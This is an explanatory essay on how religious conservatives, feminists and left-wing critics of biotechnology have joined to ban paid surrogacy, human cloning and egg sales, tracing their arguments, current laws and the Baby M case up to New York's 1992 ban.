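# Alliances of Religious Conservatives and Feminists Behind Bans on Surrogacy, Cloning and Egg Sales

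## What the bans forbid and who joined to pass them

Since the 1980s, religious conservatives and feminists have campaigned for the same laws against paid surrogacy, human cloning and the sale of human eggs, though they disagree about abortion and much else. Parts of the left that distrust biotechnology companies have often joined them. Groups like these, which disagree on most political questions but work for the same law, form a cross-ideological coalition. *The global push to ban surrogacy*, in Solicitors Journal, describes "an unusual alliance" in the present campaign against surrogacy, but the alliance is about forty years old. Since 2025, another coalition of left and right has sought a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in almost all intellectual work. Its organisers and opponents can look to the older campaigns for precedent if they know what those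 campaigns wanted to forbid.

### The practices

In surrogacy, a woman carries a child for another person or couple to raise. *State lawmakers to explore banning foreign nationals from using Texas surrogates* (Ma, 2026) lists families with fertility problems and LGBTQ+ families among the most common users of surrogacy. Nobody knows how many surrogate births there are in the United States, because the contracts are private and the government collects no data.

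The most important legal distinction is between commercial surrogacy, in which a woman is paid more than her expenses to carry a pregnancy for another person or couple, and altruistic surrogacy, in which she receives only her expenses. Everyday speech blurs the two. In *Surrogacy and the Politics of Commodification*, the Columbia law professor Elizabeth Scott (2009) describes how Americans came to speak of surrogates as altruists who give "the gift of life", even though a contract binds them and they collect a fee.

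Surrogacy also differs by whose egg it uses. In traditional surrogacy, the surrogate uses her own egg and usually conceives by artificial insemination with the intended father's sperm. In gestational surrogacy, a clinic makes an embryo from another woman's egg by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and transfers it to the surrogate, who has no genetic tie to the child. British guidance such as Durham SCP's *Surrogacy* calls these "partial" and "total" surrogacy. Baby M, the child in the New Jersey custody case that shaped the American debate in the late 1980s, was born through traditional surrogacy. Gestational surrogacy has since largely replaced it, and Scott argues that this change helped surrogacy politically because it is harder to accuse a woman of selling her baby when the baby is not genetically hers.

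To clone a human being, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the procedure works, the egg develops into an embryo with almost the same genes as the person who gave the cell. Scientists made Dolly the sheep this way, and the news of her in 1997 prompted the first bills in Congress against human cloning. Reproductive and research cloning use the same steps to create the embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then transfer it to a woman's uterus in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for study or for its stem cells, and destroy it.

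Legislators can therefore ban making cloned embryos, which stops both kinds of cloning, or ban transferring them to a uterus, which stops only births. Opponents of research cloning call the transfer-only ban "clone-and-kill". *Cloning Policy in the United States*, in The New Atlantis, takes their side and explains that they use the name because such a ban leaves scientists nothing to do with a cloned embryo except freeze or destroy it. The cloning bills in Congress failed over whether to ban making cloned embryos or only transferring them.

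Research cloning also uses up eggs, and the women who provide them take hormones and undergo a minor operation. The procedure and its risks are much the same when the eggs go to patients who cannot conceive with their own, yet lawmakers have often treated the two uses differently. According to The New Atlantis, American fertility clinics typically paid around $5,000 a cycle in about 2015, and the federal ban on selling organs did not cover eggs. At that time, California let the clinics pay for eggs but limited payment for research eggs to direct expenses. Publicly funded laboratories in California therefore could not use the cell lines that Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon had made by cloning in 2013, because the team had paid its egg providers up to $5,000.

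### Two objections in one word

Critics of all three practices object to commodification, the treatment as merchandise of something they believe nobody should buy or sell. Scott separates two objections that the word combines.

Critics who raise the coercion objection argue that poverty, inequality or ignorance makes a sale less than free. For example, a woman might agree to carry a stranger's child for pay only because her rent is overdue. Critics who raise the corruption objection argue that selling a thing degrades it, even when the seller consents freely. Even if the same woman were comfortably off, had taken legal advice and was glad to do it, they could still object that the contract pays a mother not to bond with her child, and that this should not be for sale.

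The coercion and corruption objections lead to different laws. Higher pay, an independent lawyer and medical insurance would all weaken the coercion objection, so a lawmaker who holds only that objection might settle for regulation. None of these measures would address the corruption objection. Another weakness of the coercion objection is that a ban takes the offer away from the poor woman and leaves her poor. Anyone who relies on the corruption objection avoids that difficulty, but has to tell a willing woman that she may not earn the money because of a value she does not share.

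Cloning fits this vocabulary less well than surrogacy does, because a scientist could clone an embryo without paying anyone. The coercion objection applies mainly to how researchers obtain the eggs. The New Atlantis cites South Korea, where women were coerced into giving eggs for Hwang Woo Suk's fraudulent cloning research.

### The partners

The Catholic Church brought the most settled doctrine. In 1987 Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, issued a Vatican instruction on reproductive technologies, and the American bishops built on it to argue that surrogacy contracts were baby-selling that undermined the family, degraded women and harmed children. The Church regards the embryo as a human life from conception and objects to IVF itself, so it opposes surrogacy whether paid or unpaid, and cloning whether for research or reproduction. Its diplomats also make the secular argument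 that women may be coerced into surrogacy by economic need, though Church doctrine does not depend on it. At an event in New York in March 2026 with Italy, Türkiye and Paraguay, the Holy See Mission (2026) acknowledged that many people see surrogacy as a compassionate solution but said that many surrogates give economic need as their main reason for becoming surrogates.

Other religious conservatives include the Family Research Council, which filed a brief in the Baby M case, and ADF International, a Christian legal group active at the United Nations. Luthra (2026) reports in *Why abortion opponents are turning their attention to banning surrogacy* that American anti-abortion organisations have recently taken more interest in a ban.

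Feminists critical of reproductive markets begin with the contract's effect on the woman. The essayist Katha Pollitt, writing about Baby M, called surrogacy "reproductive prostitution", a purchase of women's bodies by men. These feminists generally defend legal abortion, so they will not join a campaign because of the embryo's right to life. How many feminists they speak for is disputed. In *"Wombs for Rent" or Bodily Autonomy*, Gilroy (2022) argues that groups such as Stop Surrogacy Now and the Feminist International Network of Resistance to Reproductive and Genetic Engineering do not represent most feminist thought in the United States. Gilroy practises fertility law and favours access to these technologies, but the judgement is consistent with Scott's finding that American women's groups had withdrawn from the issue by 2009.

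Left-wing critics of biotechnology companies ask who profits and who bears the risk. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, whose work Gilroy summarises, argues that "baby markets" are not free because they operate in an unequal society: buyers pay a premium for eggs and sperm from white donors, and white Americans have hired women of colour in poorer countries to carry their children. People in this camp usually accept IVF and abortion, and they want the law to control the industry. The camp overlaps with the feminists, and Roberts belongs to both. The scale of the cross-border trade is uncertain. *Map of Countries Impacted Most by Trump Birthright Citizen Surrogacy Order*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian organisation that shares many of these concerns, gives an estimate that parents living abroad account for 30 percent of American surrogacy births. Ma's sources in Texas,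 who work with surrogacy or advocate for it, say the share of foreign nationals is small.

Adoption and child-welfare groups also joined the American campaigns of the 1980s. They feared that paid surrogacy would weaken the rule against buying babies for adoption.

### The opponents

Fertility clinics, surrogacy agencies and the lawyers who draft the contracts have a financial stake in defeating a ban. Infertile people have a more sympathetic reason to oppose one, and some can bring to a hearing a child who would not have been born under a ban. Gay men who want a genetically related child depend on surrogacy more than most. Courtney Joslin, a family-law scholar whom Gilroy cites, found that the interest groups that worked on the permissive surrogacy laws of the 2010s, when any were involved, tended to be LGBTQ+ rights groups.

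These interests do not always act together. Adam Frisby and his partner, who had a daughter through an American surrogate, petitioned the British Parliament in 2026 to make parents like them the legal parents from birth. Stop Surrogacy Now UK's *What the Surrogacy Petition Debate really told us* (2026), a hostile account, describes the couple as arriving alone, apparently without support from the country's other campaigners for reform.

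Scientists and patients' groups entered the argument over research cloning, which they hoped would lead to treatments. They had public funding in some places. A 2004 ballot initiative in California, for example, committed $3 billion over ten years to stem-cell research, including cloning. Scientists were less clearly opposed to restrictions on paying for eggs, since the National Academy of Sciences endorsed paying research donors no more than their direct expenses.

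The last group of opponents is feminists who defend a woman's right to contract. Their opposition is awkward for feminists who support the bans, because both sides start from the same concern. These opponents apply the slogan "my body, my choice" to surrogacy. During the Baby M case, some were also repelled by the claim that Whitehead, the surrogate, should keep the child because motherhood is sacred. They argue that if the state may forbid a pregnancy contract for a woman's own good, it could use the same power against abortion.

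### The law in late 2026

Italy has one of the strictest surrogacy bans. A 2004 law punishes anyone who carries out, organises or advertises surrogacy, paid or unpaid, with three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. The Senato della Repubblica's *Modifica all'articolo 12 della legge 19 febbraio 2004, n. 40* (2024) extended the penalties to Italian citizens who commit the offence abroad. In Britain, the Surrogacy Arrangements Act 1985 makes it a crime to negotiate surrogacy on a commercial basis, but exempts surrogates and intended parents acting on their own behalf. Surrogates may receive reasonable expenses, and courts will not enforce the agreement. The British government has said that it is "not in a position" to bring forward reform immediately, according to Surrogacy360's *Surrogacy in the News*.

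A survey of national laws on the blog Equal Rights 4 Women Worldwide (2025) lists Australia and India among the countries that allow only altruistic surrogacy. It lists Georgia, Israel, Russia and Ukraine among those that allow commercial surrogacy, although Russia has closed it to foreigners. Georgia and Ukraine may soon tighten their laws. Georgia plans to ban surrogacy, according to O'Reilly (2026) in *Intending parents left 'distressed' as Georgia plans surrogacy ban*. Ukraine's parliament has two bills to restrict surrogacy for foreigners, with prison terms of up to five years, according to Дяченко (2026) in *Сурогатне материнство в Україні 2026*.

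Chile has no surrogacy law and two rival proposals. In July 2026 a lower-house committee approved a bill to ban both paid and unpaid surrogacy, CNN Chile reported in *Avanza proyecto*. In September a Senate committee voted to consider a bill to regulate altruistic surrogacy, according to Senado de Chile's *Gestación por subrogación altruista* (2026). No treaty bans surrogacy, but in June Chile's government had joined Italy in calling for an international moratorium, which would halt the practice for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Ireland, Canada and Mexico argued against the proposal, Deseret News (2026) reports.

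The United States leaves surrogacy mostly to the states, several of which have repealed bans since 1993. Physicians Surrogacy, a commercial surrogacy agency, places California among the most supportive states and Louisiana, which has criminal prohibitions, among the least. A 2004 Illinois law makes the intended parents the legal parents at birth if they meet its conditions. The federal government has acted through citizenship policy. President Trump's order of August 6, *Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (White House, 2026), told agencies not to issue citizenship documents to a child when neither parent is a citizen and the parents paid a surrogate in the United States. On November 25 a federal judge blocked the order for a class of affected families (Curran, 2026, *Federal judge blocks Trump's birthright citizenship order*). Texas state senators are exploring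 a ban on contracts between foreign nationals and Texan surrogates, ahead of the session that starts in January 2027.

Neither objection to commodification explains which acts and uses the American and Ukrainian measures cover. If payment coerces a surrogate or degrades pregnancy, it does so just as much when the customer is local.

Cloning law has changed less. No federal statute in the United States forbids cloning for either reproduction or research, though the Food and Drug Administration has claimed authority over reproductive cloning since 1998, and since the mid-1990s Congress has withheld money from research that creates or destroys embryos. In about 2015, The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning, including Arizona and Virginia, and ten that banned only reproductive cloning, including California and New Jersey. More than half the states had no cloning law.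 Canada banned both kinds in a 2004 act that defines a clone by its genes rather than by the laboratory method, so the ban would also cover new techniques. Britain has permitted research cloning under regulation since 2001. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning, with 84 countries in favour.

Laws on paying for eggs vary. The Canadian act forbids paying women for eggs for any purpose, Italy's 2004 law punishes trade in eggs, sperm and embryos, and Sweden limits payment to direct expenses. In the United States, in about 2015, Massachusetts joined California in barring payment for research eggs, while New York let even publicly supported laboratories pay for them.

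## Finding a demand that both sides can support

Religious conservatives and feminists had to agree on what a law should forbid before they could campaign for it together, and they began from different premises. Most of these premises were in print by 1990. Several date from 1987, when the Vatican issued its instruction on reproductive technologies and a New Jersey judge enforced the surrogacy contract in the Baby M case. The state's Supreme Court overturned that ruling the next year.

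### How each partner reaches a ban

In 1987 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, issued its *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin*, usually called *Donum Vitae*. The document's two main premises are that a human being has the rights of a person from conception and that a married couple should conceive a child only through sexual intercourse with each other. The Congregation holds that God joined two meanings in that act, the union of the couple and openness to a child, and that nobody may separate them. The Church condemns contraception for the same reason.

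The marriage premise alone rules out surrogacy. The Congregation objects that surrogacy, like the use of donated eggs or sperm, brings a third person into the marriage and deprives the child of the right to be conceived, carried and brought up by its own parents. This argument doesn't depend on payment, so the Church opposes unpaid surrogacy too. The premise also excludes IVF that uses the couple's own egg and sperm, even if no embryo dies, although the Congregation considers this less grave than using a donor. It excludes cloning because a clone would come into being without any sexual act, as the Congregation wrote a decade before the news of Dolly.

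The Congregation condemns more practices than it asks the law to ban. It wants legislators to prohibit surrogacy, embryo banks and destructive experiments on embryos, and to punish violations of the unborn child's rights. It does not explicitly ask for a ban on IVF between spouses. It also accepts that the law must sometimes tolerate what it cannot forbid without causing a greater evil, which gives a Catholic legislator some room to vote for a partial ban.

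The Church's 1987 case against surrogacy did not include the argument about women's economic need. Pope Francis made that argument in January 2024, when he called for a worldwide ban and described surrogacy as exploiting "the mother's material needs", Catholic Review reports.

Many social conservatives accept IVF and contraception, so they need an argument against surrogacy that doesn't also condemn those practices. Allen argues in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy that surrogacy trivialises the bond between a child and the woman who gives birth to it, and that a woman's womb is inalienable, meaning that she cannot sign over its use to somebody else. On this view, carrying a child makes a woman its mother, so a contract to separate them is wrong however much she is paid, but a married couple who use IVF and carry their own child do nothing wrong.

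Pollitt comes close to this in *The Strange Case of Baby M* (1987), which she wrote for The Nation while pregnant. She describes a relationship with her child that began before birth, and objects to treating pregnancy as a service to the father. But she leaves open whether this feeling of a relationship comes from biology, social conditioning or fantasy, and she does not think it gives women a natural duty to be mothers.

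Pollitt's main argument is about money and power. William Stern, the father in the case, and his wife had a combined income of more than $90,000. They spent $25,000 on the arrangement. Mary Beth Whitehead, the surrogate, was to get $10,000 of that, which Pollitt calculates as about $1.50 an hour. The law forbids people to sell a kidney because money could tempt them to risk their health. Pollitt thinks selling a pregnancy is more like selling a kidney than selling blood or sperm, because no woman can know beforehand what harm it might do to her body.

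Pollitt also argues that Whitehead promised something nobody can promise, "not to fall in love with her baby". Scott recounts that the New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned similarly, holding that a woman's decision before the birth can never be fully informed. Better pay does less to answer this argument than it does to answer the argument from poverty, because a rich woman with a good lawyer cannot foresee her feelings either. But the argument supports a right to change one's mind after the birth better than it supports a ban. Pollitt expects that brokers would never let such a right work properly, because they depend on the father's fee. She wants courts to refuse to enforce the contracts, so that the father bears the risk and the broker loses the business.

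Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, gives the fullest version of the corruption objection. Radin, a legal scholar, asks which things people should be free to give away but not to sell. Her answer starts from what makes someone a particular person. Some possessions are fungible, meaning that money or a substitute can replace them without loss to the owner. Bodily integrity and the tie between parent and child are not fungible, and Radin argues that people who learn to think of them as priced goods come to think less of themselves and others. She fears a domino effect in which a market price for some babies would make it hard for other parents not to wonder how much their own would sell for.

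Radin hesitates to ban paid surrogacy because of what she calls the double bind. A ban by itself leaves poor women poor, but letting them sell reproductive services may deepen their subordination. She thinks justice therefore requires redistributing wealth and power, but lawmakers have to choose a rule in the meantime. She also considers banning unpaid surrogacy, because it may reinforce the idea that women exist to serve and may leave children waiting for adoption, but decides this would be too utopian while people care so much about having genetic offspring. For now, she would forbid payment beyond reasonable out-of-pocket expenses and let women carry children as a gift.

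The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1990 that parents hold their rights over a child in trust, for the child's benefit, and that a surrogacy contract lets adults transfer those rights for their own benefit, as if the rights were property. In a passage that Scott quotes, Anderson also argues that treating women's capacity to bear children as a commodity degrades women. McLachlan and Swales, who defend enforceable contracts, deny that surrogacy commodifies children or harms their interests.

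Other feminists reject Radin's exemption for gifts. Janice Raymond, in *Reproductive Gifts and Gift Giving* (1990), objects to the praise of altruism itself. She thinks altruism gets much of its authority from being seen as the opposite of commerce. Pollitt mentions a family matriarch who pressed one relative to bear a child for another. If pressure is the problem, a sister may find it harder to refuse than a stranger who is offered money.

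The left's argument against cloning is more about companies than about consent. Jeremy Rifkin, a long-standing campaigner against biotechnology, made it in *Fusion Biopolitics*, which The Nation published in early 2002 as the Senate prepared to vote on a cloning ban. He argued that cloning a child fixes its genes in advance and so makes the child a product built to specification. Companies had already patented human embryos and stem cells, he wrote, which gave them ownership of the means of production. Rifkin calls the result commercial eugenics, in which customers and firms decide which traits to reproduce and no government has to order it.

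Research cloning produces no child, so Rifkin has to rely on the patents, the market in eggs that the research would create, and a forecast that the techniques will lead to designed babies. Wesley J. Smith, a conservative ally, added to the forecast in *Strange Clonefellows* (2002), arguing that cloned embryos would give scientists large numbers of genetically identical subjects on which to perfect genetic engineering. This may be right, but an opponent can answer it by proposing to ban only the design of babies. The Church needs no forecast because it considers destroying the embryo wrong in itself.

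### Six cases

The table applies each premise on its own to the same six practices. Where the writers gave no verdict, the entry is an inference from the premise. "No objection" means that the premise gives no reason for a ban, though people who hold it may have other reasons.

| Premise | Paid surrogacy | Unpaid surrogacy | Paid eggs | IVF within marriage | Research cloning | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
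| An embryo is a person from conception (Church) | Against if embryos die | Against if embryos die | No objection | Against if embryos die | Against | Against |
| Children should come from intercourse between spouses (Church) | Against | Against | Against, as is free donation | Against | Against | No objection |
| Nobody should contract to part a child from the woman who bears it (social conservatives) | Against | Against | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection |
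| Consent given from need or ignorance is not free (feminists) | Against | Against if relatives press her | Against if the woman is poor or ill-informed | No objection | Against only if women give eggs on these terms | No objection |
| Reproductive capacities should not be for sale (feminists) | Against | No objection | Against | No objection | Against only if researchers buy eggs | No objection |
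| Companies should not design or own human life (left) | Against if buyers select traits | No objection | Against if price depends on traits | Against if parents select traits | Against | No objection |

All the partners can find a reason to oppose paid surrogacy, and most can find one to oppose paying for eggs. Feminists disagree about whether to oppose unpaid arrangements. Opposition to research cloning unites the Church with the left, but the feminist premises apply only to how scientists obtain the eggs. Only the Church's premises lead to a ban on abortion, or on IVF for a married couple when no one selects the embryos.

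People who agree that a practice is wrong may still disagree about what the law should do. The socialist writers in Against the Current (1987) condemned surrogacy and opposed enforcing the contracts, but thought that "legal prohibition would make things worse". They preferred to protect the birth mother and remove the brokers' profits. During the Baby M trial, the New Jersey chapter of the National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest American feminist organisation, could agree only that the law on surrogacy should not turn women into criminals. The demand most likely to unite these groups was therefore a law that voided the contract and penalised the broker but not the surrogate. The Church wanted the law to go further, but could regard this as a first step.

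The same pattern appears among feminists who work on biotechnology. Judy Norsigian, a co-author of *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, signed the left's 2002 statement in favour of a cloning ban. *Invoking 'Choice' When Discussing Surrogacy as a Feminist Concern is a Mistake* (2014), which she wrote with four others, says that some of the five were still unsure about commercial surrogacy.

Abortion is the most awkward issue for feminists. In *Surrogate Motherhood* (1988), the lawyer Lori Andrews argued that feminists who wanted a ban were using the same reasons they had fought when others used them against abortion, contraception and women's employment. If the law may presume that a woman cannot foresee how she will feel about giving up a baby, it may presume the same about an abortion. A state that forbids a risky pregnancy for a woman's own protection resembles the states that once limited women's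 working hours to protect their capacity for motherhood. Andrews also denied that enforcing the contract amounts to forced labour. By the time of the dispute, the woman has already given birth and owes no further service, so giving the father the child is much like enforcing any custody order.

Other feminists, such as Carmel Shalev, argue that the law demeans women when it refuses to recognise their contracts, because it treats them as unable to bind themselves as men do (McKinnon 2019, in *Issues in Political Theory*). The Institute for Family Studies, which has its own doubts about surrogacy, attributes to liberal feminists the argument that if a woman may pay to end a pregnancy, she should be free to accept pay for continuing one.

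Pollitt had anticipated some of this. She replies that the contract disposes of a child, who is a separate person and not part of the woman's body. She adds that the contract could give a man powers over a pregnant woman that the law otherwise denies him, such as a say in which drugs she takes or whether she has a Caesarean. A feminist can therefore defend abortion and oppose surrogacy contracts from one premise, that no man should control a woman's pregnancy. This answers the argument from parity well, but it does less to support the claim about uninformed consent, which remains open to Andrews's objection. A coalition that relies on that claim creates a problem for its feminist members that they avoid when they argue against the man's control.

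### Intrinsic value against utility

Rifkin thought social conservatives and the left shared a principle as well as a list of practices they opposed, because both defend the intrinsic value of life against people who measure it by its usefulness. He acknowledged that the two groups oppose cloning "for different reasons" and champion different "life issues", with conservatives defending the unborn and the family, and the left defending the poor, women, animals and the environment. He still expected the alliance to outlast the cloning bill, with conservatives increasingly breaking with free-market libertarians over biotechnology, and left activists with social democratic parties. He told Smith that the question would matter as much to the morality of the next century as slavery had to that of the nineteenth.

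The Congregation writes that no objective, however noble, can justify experiments on living embryos, and Rifkin would respond similarly to a scientist who promised cures from cloning. The two sides agree most closely about the wish for a child. The Congregation denies that spouses have a right to one, since a child is a gift and nobody can own it. Pollitt, who otherwise complains of the Vatican's "political arrogance", says that it was right on this point and that people have only the right to try. Neither would accept that a surrogate's willingness and a couple's happiness are enough to justify surrogacy.

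The obvious objection is that the two sides mean different things by the words they share. When the Congregation speaks of the value of human life, it means that each embryo has a right not to be killed. The signatories of the left's 2002 statement cannot all have meant that, because one of them ran the Abortion Access Project. They opposed reducing human life to "research tools, manufactured products, commodities, and utilities", a phrase Smith quotes with approval. Their complaint was about how companies treat life in general, so it does not apply to a woman who ends a pregnancy, since she does not manufacture or sell anything. The two sides also differ over dignity. The Congregation attributes it partly to procreation within marriage, whereas a feminist such as Pollitt thinks a surrogate loses it when others use her as an instrument.

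The alliance's members disagree about abortion and spare IVF embryos, which they should not do if Rifkin were right that a single value explained the alliance. Not all feminist critics believe in intrinsic value, either. Debra Satz argues in *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor* that selling reproductive labour is not degrading in itself and becomes objectionable only in a particular social context. Phillips (2017) discusses Vida Panitch's proposal to separate the critique of commodification entirely from the critique of exploitation, partly because ethnographers who study surrogates find the commodification critique moralising. Rifkin did identify an opponent both sides share, the person who thinks benefits and consent are enough. This is useful to a campaign even though it does not show that the two sides hold the same principle.

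Campaigners have made good use of the ambiguity. Kathleen Sloan, a former board member of NOW who supports abortion rights, wrote in Public Discourse in 2015 about her work with opponents of abortion against surrogacy. She lists nine things they all oppose, including the commodification of women, the breaking of the bond between mother and child, health risks and "designer" children. The list does not mention embryos' rights or marriage. A Catholic and a socialist could reach nearly all of its conclusions independently, and it does not include the reasoning behind them.

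### Agreement without shared reasons

Political theorists have described several ways people can support the same rule for different reasons, and how long the support is likely to last depends on which of these applies.

In a modus vivendi, each side accepts a rule because it cannot get what it wants without unacceptable losses. John Rawls gives the example of sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Both believed a ruler should suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only while neither could win. Such a truce is likely to end when the balance of power shifts.

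Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice for moral reasons found within their own beliefs. A Christian might support freedom of conscience because God wants faith to be free, and a secular liberal because people should direct their own lives. The difference is that each group would keep the principle even after it had become strong enough to impose something else.

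In the Harvard Law Review in 1995, Cass Sunstein described a narrower kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorized. Rawls's citizens agree on general principles and may disagree about how to apply them, while Sunstein's participants agree on a particular result, perhaps with a modest reason for it, and leave the general principles unstated. For example, people can vote to protect an endangered species because they revere nature or because they hope to find a medicine in it, and they do well to keep quiet about the difference. Their agreement on that case should hold even if the balance of power shifts, as long as each side's own reason still applies. It gives little guidance on a new case, where each side has to go back to its own theory.

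A ban on surrogacy or cloning is too narrow to be an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, but his test is still useful. If the Church could write the law alone, it would extend the ban on paid surrogacy to unpaid surrogacy and also prohibit embryo research and abortion. If Radin could write it, she would keep the ban on payment and the exemption for gifts. Both would therefore keep the ban on paid surrogacy, but the Church would remove the limit on its scope, which Radin accepts on principle and the Church accepts only because it lacks the votes. So the partners have the kind of agreement Sunstein describes about the minimum the law should forbid, and a modus vivendi about everything beyond it. A feminist who joins such a campaign has little reason to fear that the Church will stop supporting the ban on paid surrogacy, but she has good reason to ask what further bans it will seek.

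Changes in circumstances would affect each reason for a ban differently. If surrogates had better pay and insurance, the coalition would lose anyone who objects only to coercion by poverty. Radin's case for a ban would become stronger in a more equal society, because her main doubt about a ban is its effect on poor women. If scientists learned to make human eggs in the laboratory, research cloning would no longer put women at risk. Feminists who had opposed it for that reason could then leave the coalition, but the Church would still oppose it.

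Radin would have distrusted this arrangement. She denies that "two radically different normative discourses" can ever reach the same result, because the terms in which people argue for a law shape how they later think about its subject. Her example was the economist Richard Posner, who would punish rape partly to protect property rights in women's persons. She agreed with the punishment but thought the reasoning did harm. The reasoning behind a surrogacy ban could do harm in the same way. A legislator counting votes can ignore this, since the text of the bill is the same whoever supports it, but a feminist who accepts Radin's argument has to care whether the sponsors defend the bill as protection for women or as a defence of marriage.

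## Passing New York's ban on paid surrogacy, 1987 to 1992

In 1992 New York banned paid surrogacy, and both the state's Catholic Conference and the state chapter of the National Organization for Women lobbied for the bill. In early 1987 the legislature had been moving towards a law under which courts would enforce surrogacy contracts. Opponents stopped that bill in June, less than three months after a New Jersey judge upheld the contract in the Baby M case.

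### The Baby M case

On February 6, 1985, Mary Beth Whitehead signed a contract to bear a child for William Stern for a fee of $10,000. Under a separate contract, Stern agreed to pay $7,500 to the Infertility Center of New York, an agency run by Noel Keane. Whitehead had answered a newspaper advertisement. She and her husband had two children and had been through bankruptcy, according to the history published with Rutgers Law School's archive of the case. Stern's wife Elizabeth, a paediatrician, feared that pregnancy would worsen her multiple sclerosis.

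The contract's details later helped the campaign against surrogacy. Whitehead would get her fee only when she gave up the child, and only $1,000 if the baby were stillborn. Her only legal advice was an hour with a lawyer the agency had referred her to, before an earlier contract with another couple. A psychologist had warned the agency that she might find it hard to part with a baby. As far as the New Jersey Supreme Court could tell from the record (*In the Matter of Baby M*, 1988), nobody passed the warning on to her or to the Sterns.

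Whitehead gave birth on March 27, 1986, gave the girl to the Sterns three days later and went to their house the next day to ask for her back. The Sterns feared that Whitehead would kill herself, so they let her take the baby for a week, but she then refused to return the child. When the Sterns obtained a court order in May, the Whiteheads fled to Florida, where they moved among about twenty hotels, motels and houses until the police took the child at the end of July.

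The Baby M trial opened in January 1987 before Judge Harvey Sorkow. The courtroom had 14 public seats, and people began queuing for them at about 6:30 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Jersey's Baby M Trial*. In *Interrogating Narratives About the Global Surrogacy Market* (2010), the sociologist Susan Markens counts 131 New York Times articles on surrogacy in 1987.

Feminists, divided while the trial was about a contract, came together once it became a contest over which woman would make the better mother. Eleven of the fifteen expert witnesses testified about custody, and some applied standards that few parents would meet. One psychiatrist criticised Whitehead for saying "hooray" instead of "patty cake" when the child clapped. Scott recounts that another expert diagnosed her with a narcissistic personality disorder, partly because she dyed her hair, and thought she should have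 given the baby pots and pans to play with instead of a stuffed panda. On the last day of testimony, 124 prominent women issued a statement denouncing surrogacy and supporting Whitehead's right to keep her daughter.

The year before, Phyllis Chesler, who did much to organise this support, had published a study of mothers who lost custody of their children. She presented the trial as another such case, in which a wealthier father took a child from its mother in a biased court. Scott thinks many feminists similarly conflated surrogacy with custody disputes. If so, some of them joined the campaign because they were angry about custody law, without having decided what they thought of surrogacy contracts in general.

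Some conservatives also defended Whitehead. National Review called the bond between mother and child "the bedrock of all societies that have ever existed". This agreement alarmed the socialist feminists Brenner and Resnick, who wrote *Baby M, Family Love & the Market in Women* (1987). They thought the experts' treatment of Whitehead was disgraceful, but warned that giving birth mothers a special claim would support the belief that women exist mainly to bear children. If they had to choose, they would have given the baby to the Sterns, who had spent nine months expecting to be her parents.

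On March 31 Sorkow held that the contract was valid, ended Whitehead's parental rights and let Elizabeth Stern adopt the child at once. Whitehead appealed to the state Supreme Court, and nineteen outside individuals, groups or coalitions filed briefs. Scott found that the briefs against Sorkow's decision greatly outnumbered those in favour.

Feminists and religious conservatives filed separate briefs, so neither side had to endorse the other's view of women. Jeremy Rifkin and his Foundation on Economic Trends submitted one with Betty Friedan, Gloria Steinem, Chesler and about twenty others. The New Jersey Catholic Conference filed its own, and Concerned Women for America, Eagle Forum and the Family Research Council filed another together. Friedan and Steinem had campaigned for the Equal Rights Amendment, and Eagle Forum's founder, Phyllis Schlafly, had led the opposition to it. The two sides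 still used some similar language. The Catholic Conference called surrogacy "a new form of prostitution", and a feminist critic called the brokers "the pimps of the surrogacy movement".

On February 3, 1988, all seven justices ruled the contract void. New Jersey law already forbade payment for an adoption. The Sterns argued that they were paying for Whitehead's services, but the court rejected this because the contract did not promise her the full fee for a stillbirth. It also held that a mother could not bind herself before the birth to give up her child. The justices left the girl with William Stern because they thought this was best for her, but they cancelled the adoption and restored Whitehead's rights as the legal mother.

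The court held that Whitehead's consent was irrelevant. It compared surrogacy to work below the minimum wage, which the law forbids even if the worker is willing, and wrote that "there are, in a civilized society, some things that money cannot buy." The ruling contains both the coercion and the corruption objections, so each partner in the alliance could quote it. But it was narrower than either might have wished. Unpaid surrogacy stayed lawful as long as the woman remained free to keep the child, and the court said the legislature could change the law to permit paid contracts. The court declined to say whether surrogacy ought to be prohibited.

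### From one case to seventy bills

Legislators in other states had begun to act before the appeal was decided. Mehren and Drogin reported in *Judge Awards Father Full Custody of Baby M* that surrogacy bills were pending in twelve state legislatures on the day Sorkow ruled. By December 1987, according to Scott, legislators had introduced seventy bills in twenty-seven legislatures.

Many of these bills would have legalised and regulated surrogacy rather than banned it. Pollitt complained in The Nation in May 1987 that twenty-seven states were considering such bills. Most of the seventy failed. In North Carolina, for example, the House passed a bill on May 28, but the official record, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Surrogate Parenting* (1987), lists no action after the Senate referred it to a committee six days later.

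By late 1988 six states had passed laws that banned surrogacy contracts or declared them void. Counts from the time differ. Kaczmarski (1989), in *Drawing the Line in Surrogate Parenthood Arrangements*, found only three states with any surrogacy legislation, Arkansas, Louisiana and Nevada, but this leaves out the 1988 laws in Scott's list. The laws Scott describes from these years varied in severity:

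| State | Year | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 1987 | Made the contracts void |
| Indiana | 1988 | Made the contracts unenforceable |
| Nebraska | 1988 | Made the contracts void |
| Michigan | 1988 | Made the contracts void and payment a misdemeanour |
| Arizona | 1989 | Prohibited commercial contracts and made the surrogate the legal mother |
| North Dakota | 1989 | Made the contracts void and the surrogate the legal mother |
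| Utah | 1989 | Made the surrogate the legal mother |

Some of these laws did not need a coalition. Nebraska's passed 41 to 1, apparently after little debate, and in several states Scott found few signs of lobbying. Voiding the contracts cost a state little, since it did not have to prosecute anyone or set up an agency. New York's alliance of religious and women's groups had a harder task, because the legislature already had a plan to regulate surrogacy and the industry's largest broker did business in the state.

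### How New York changed course

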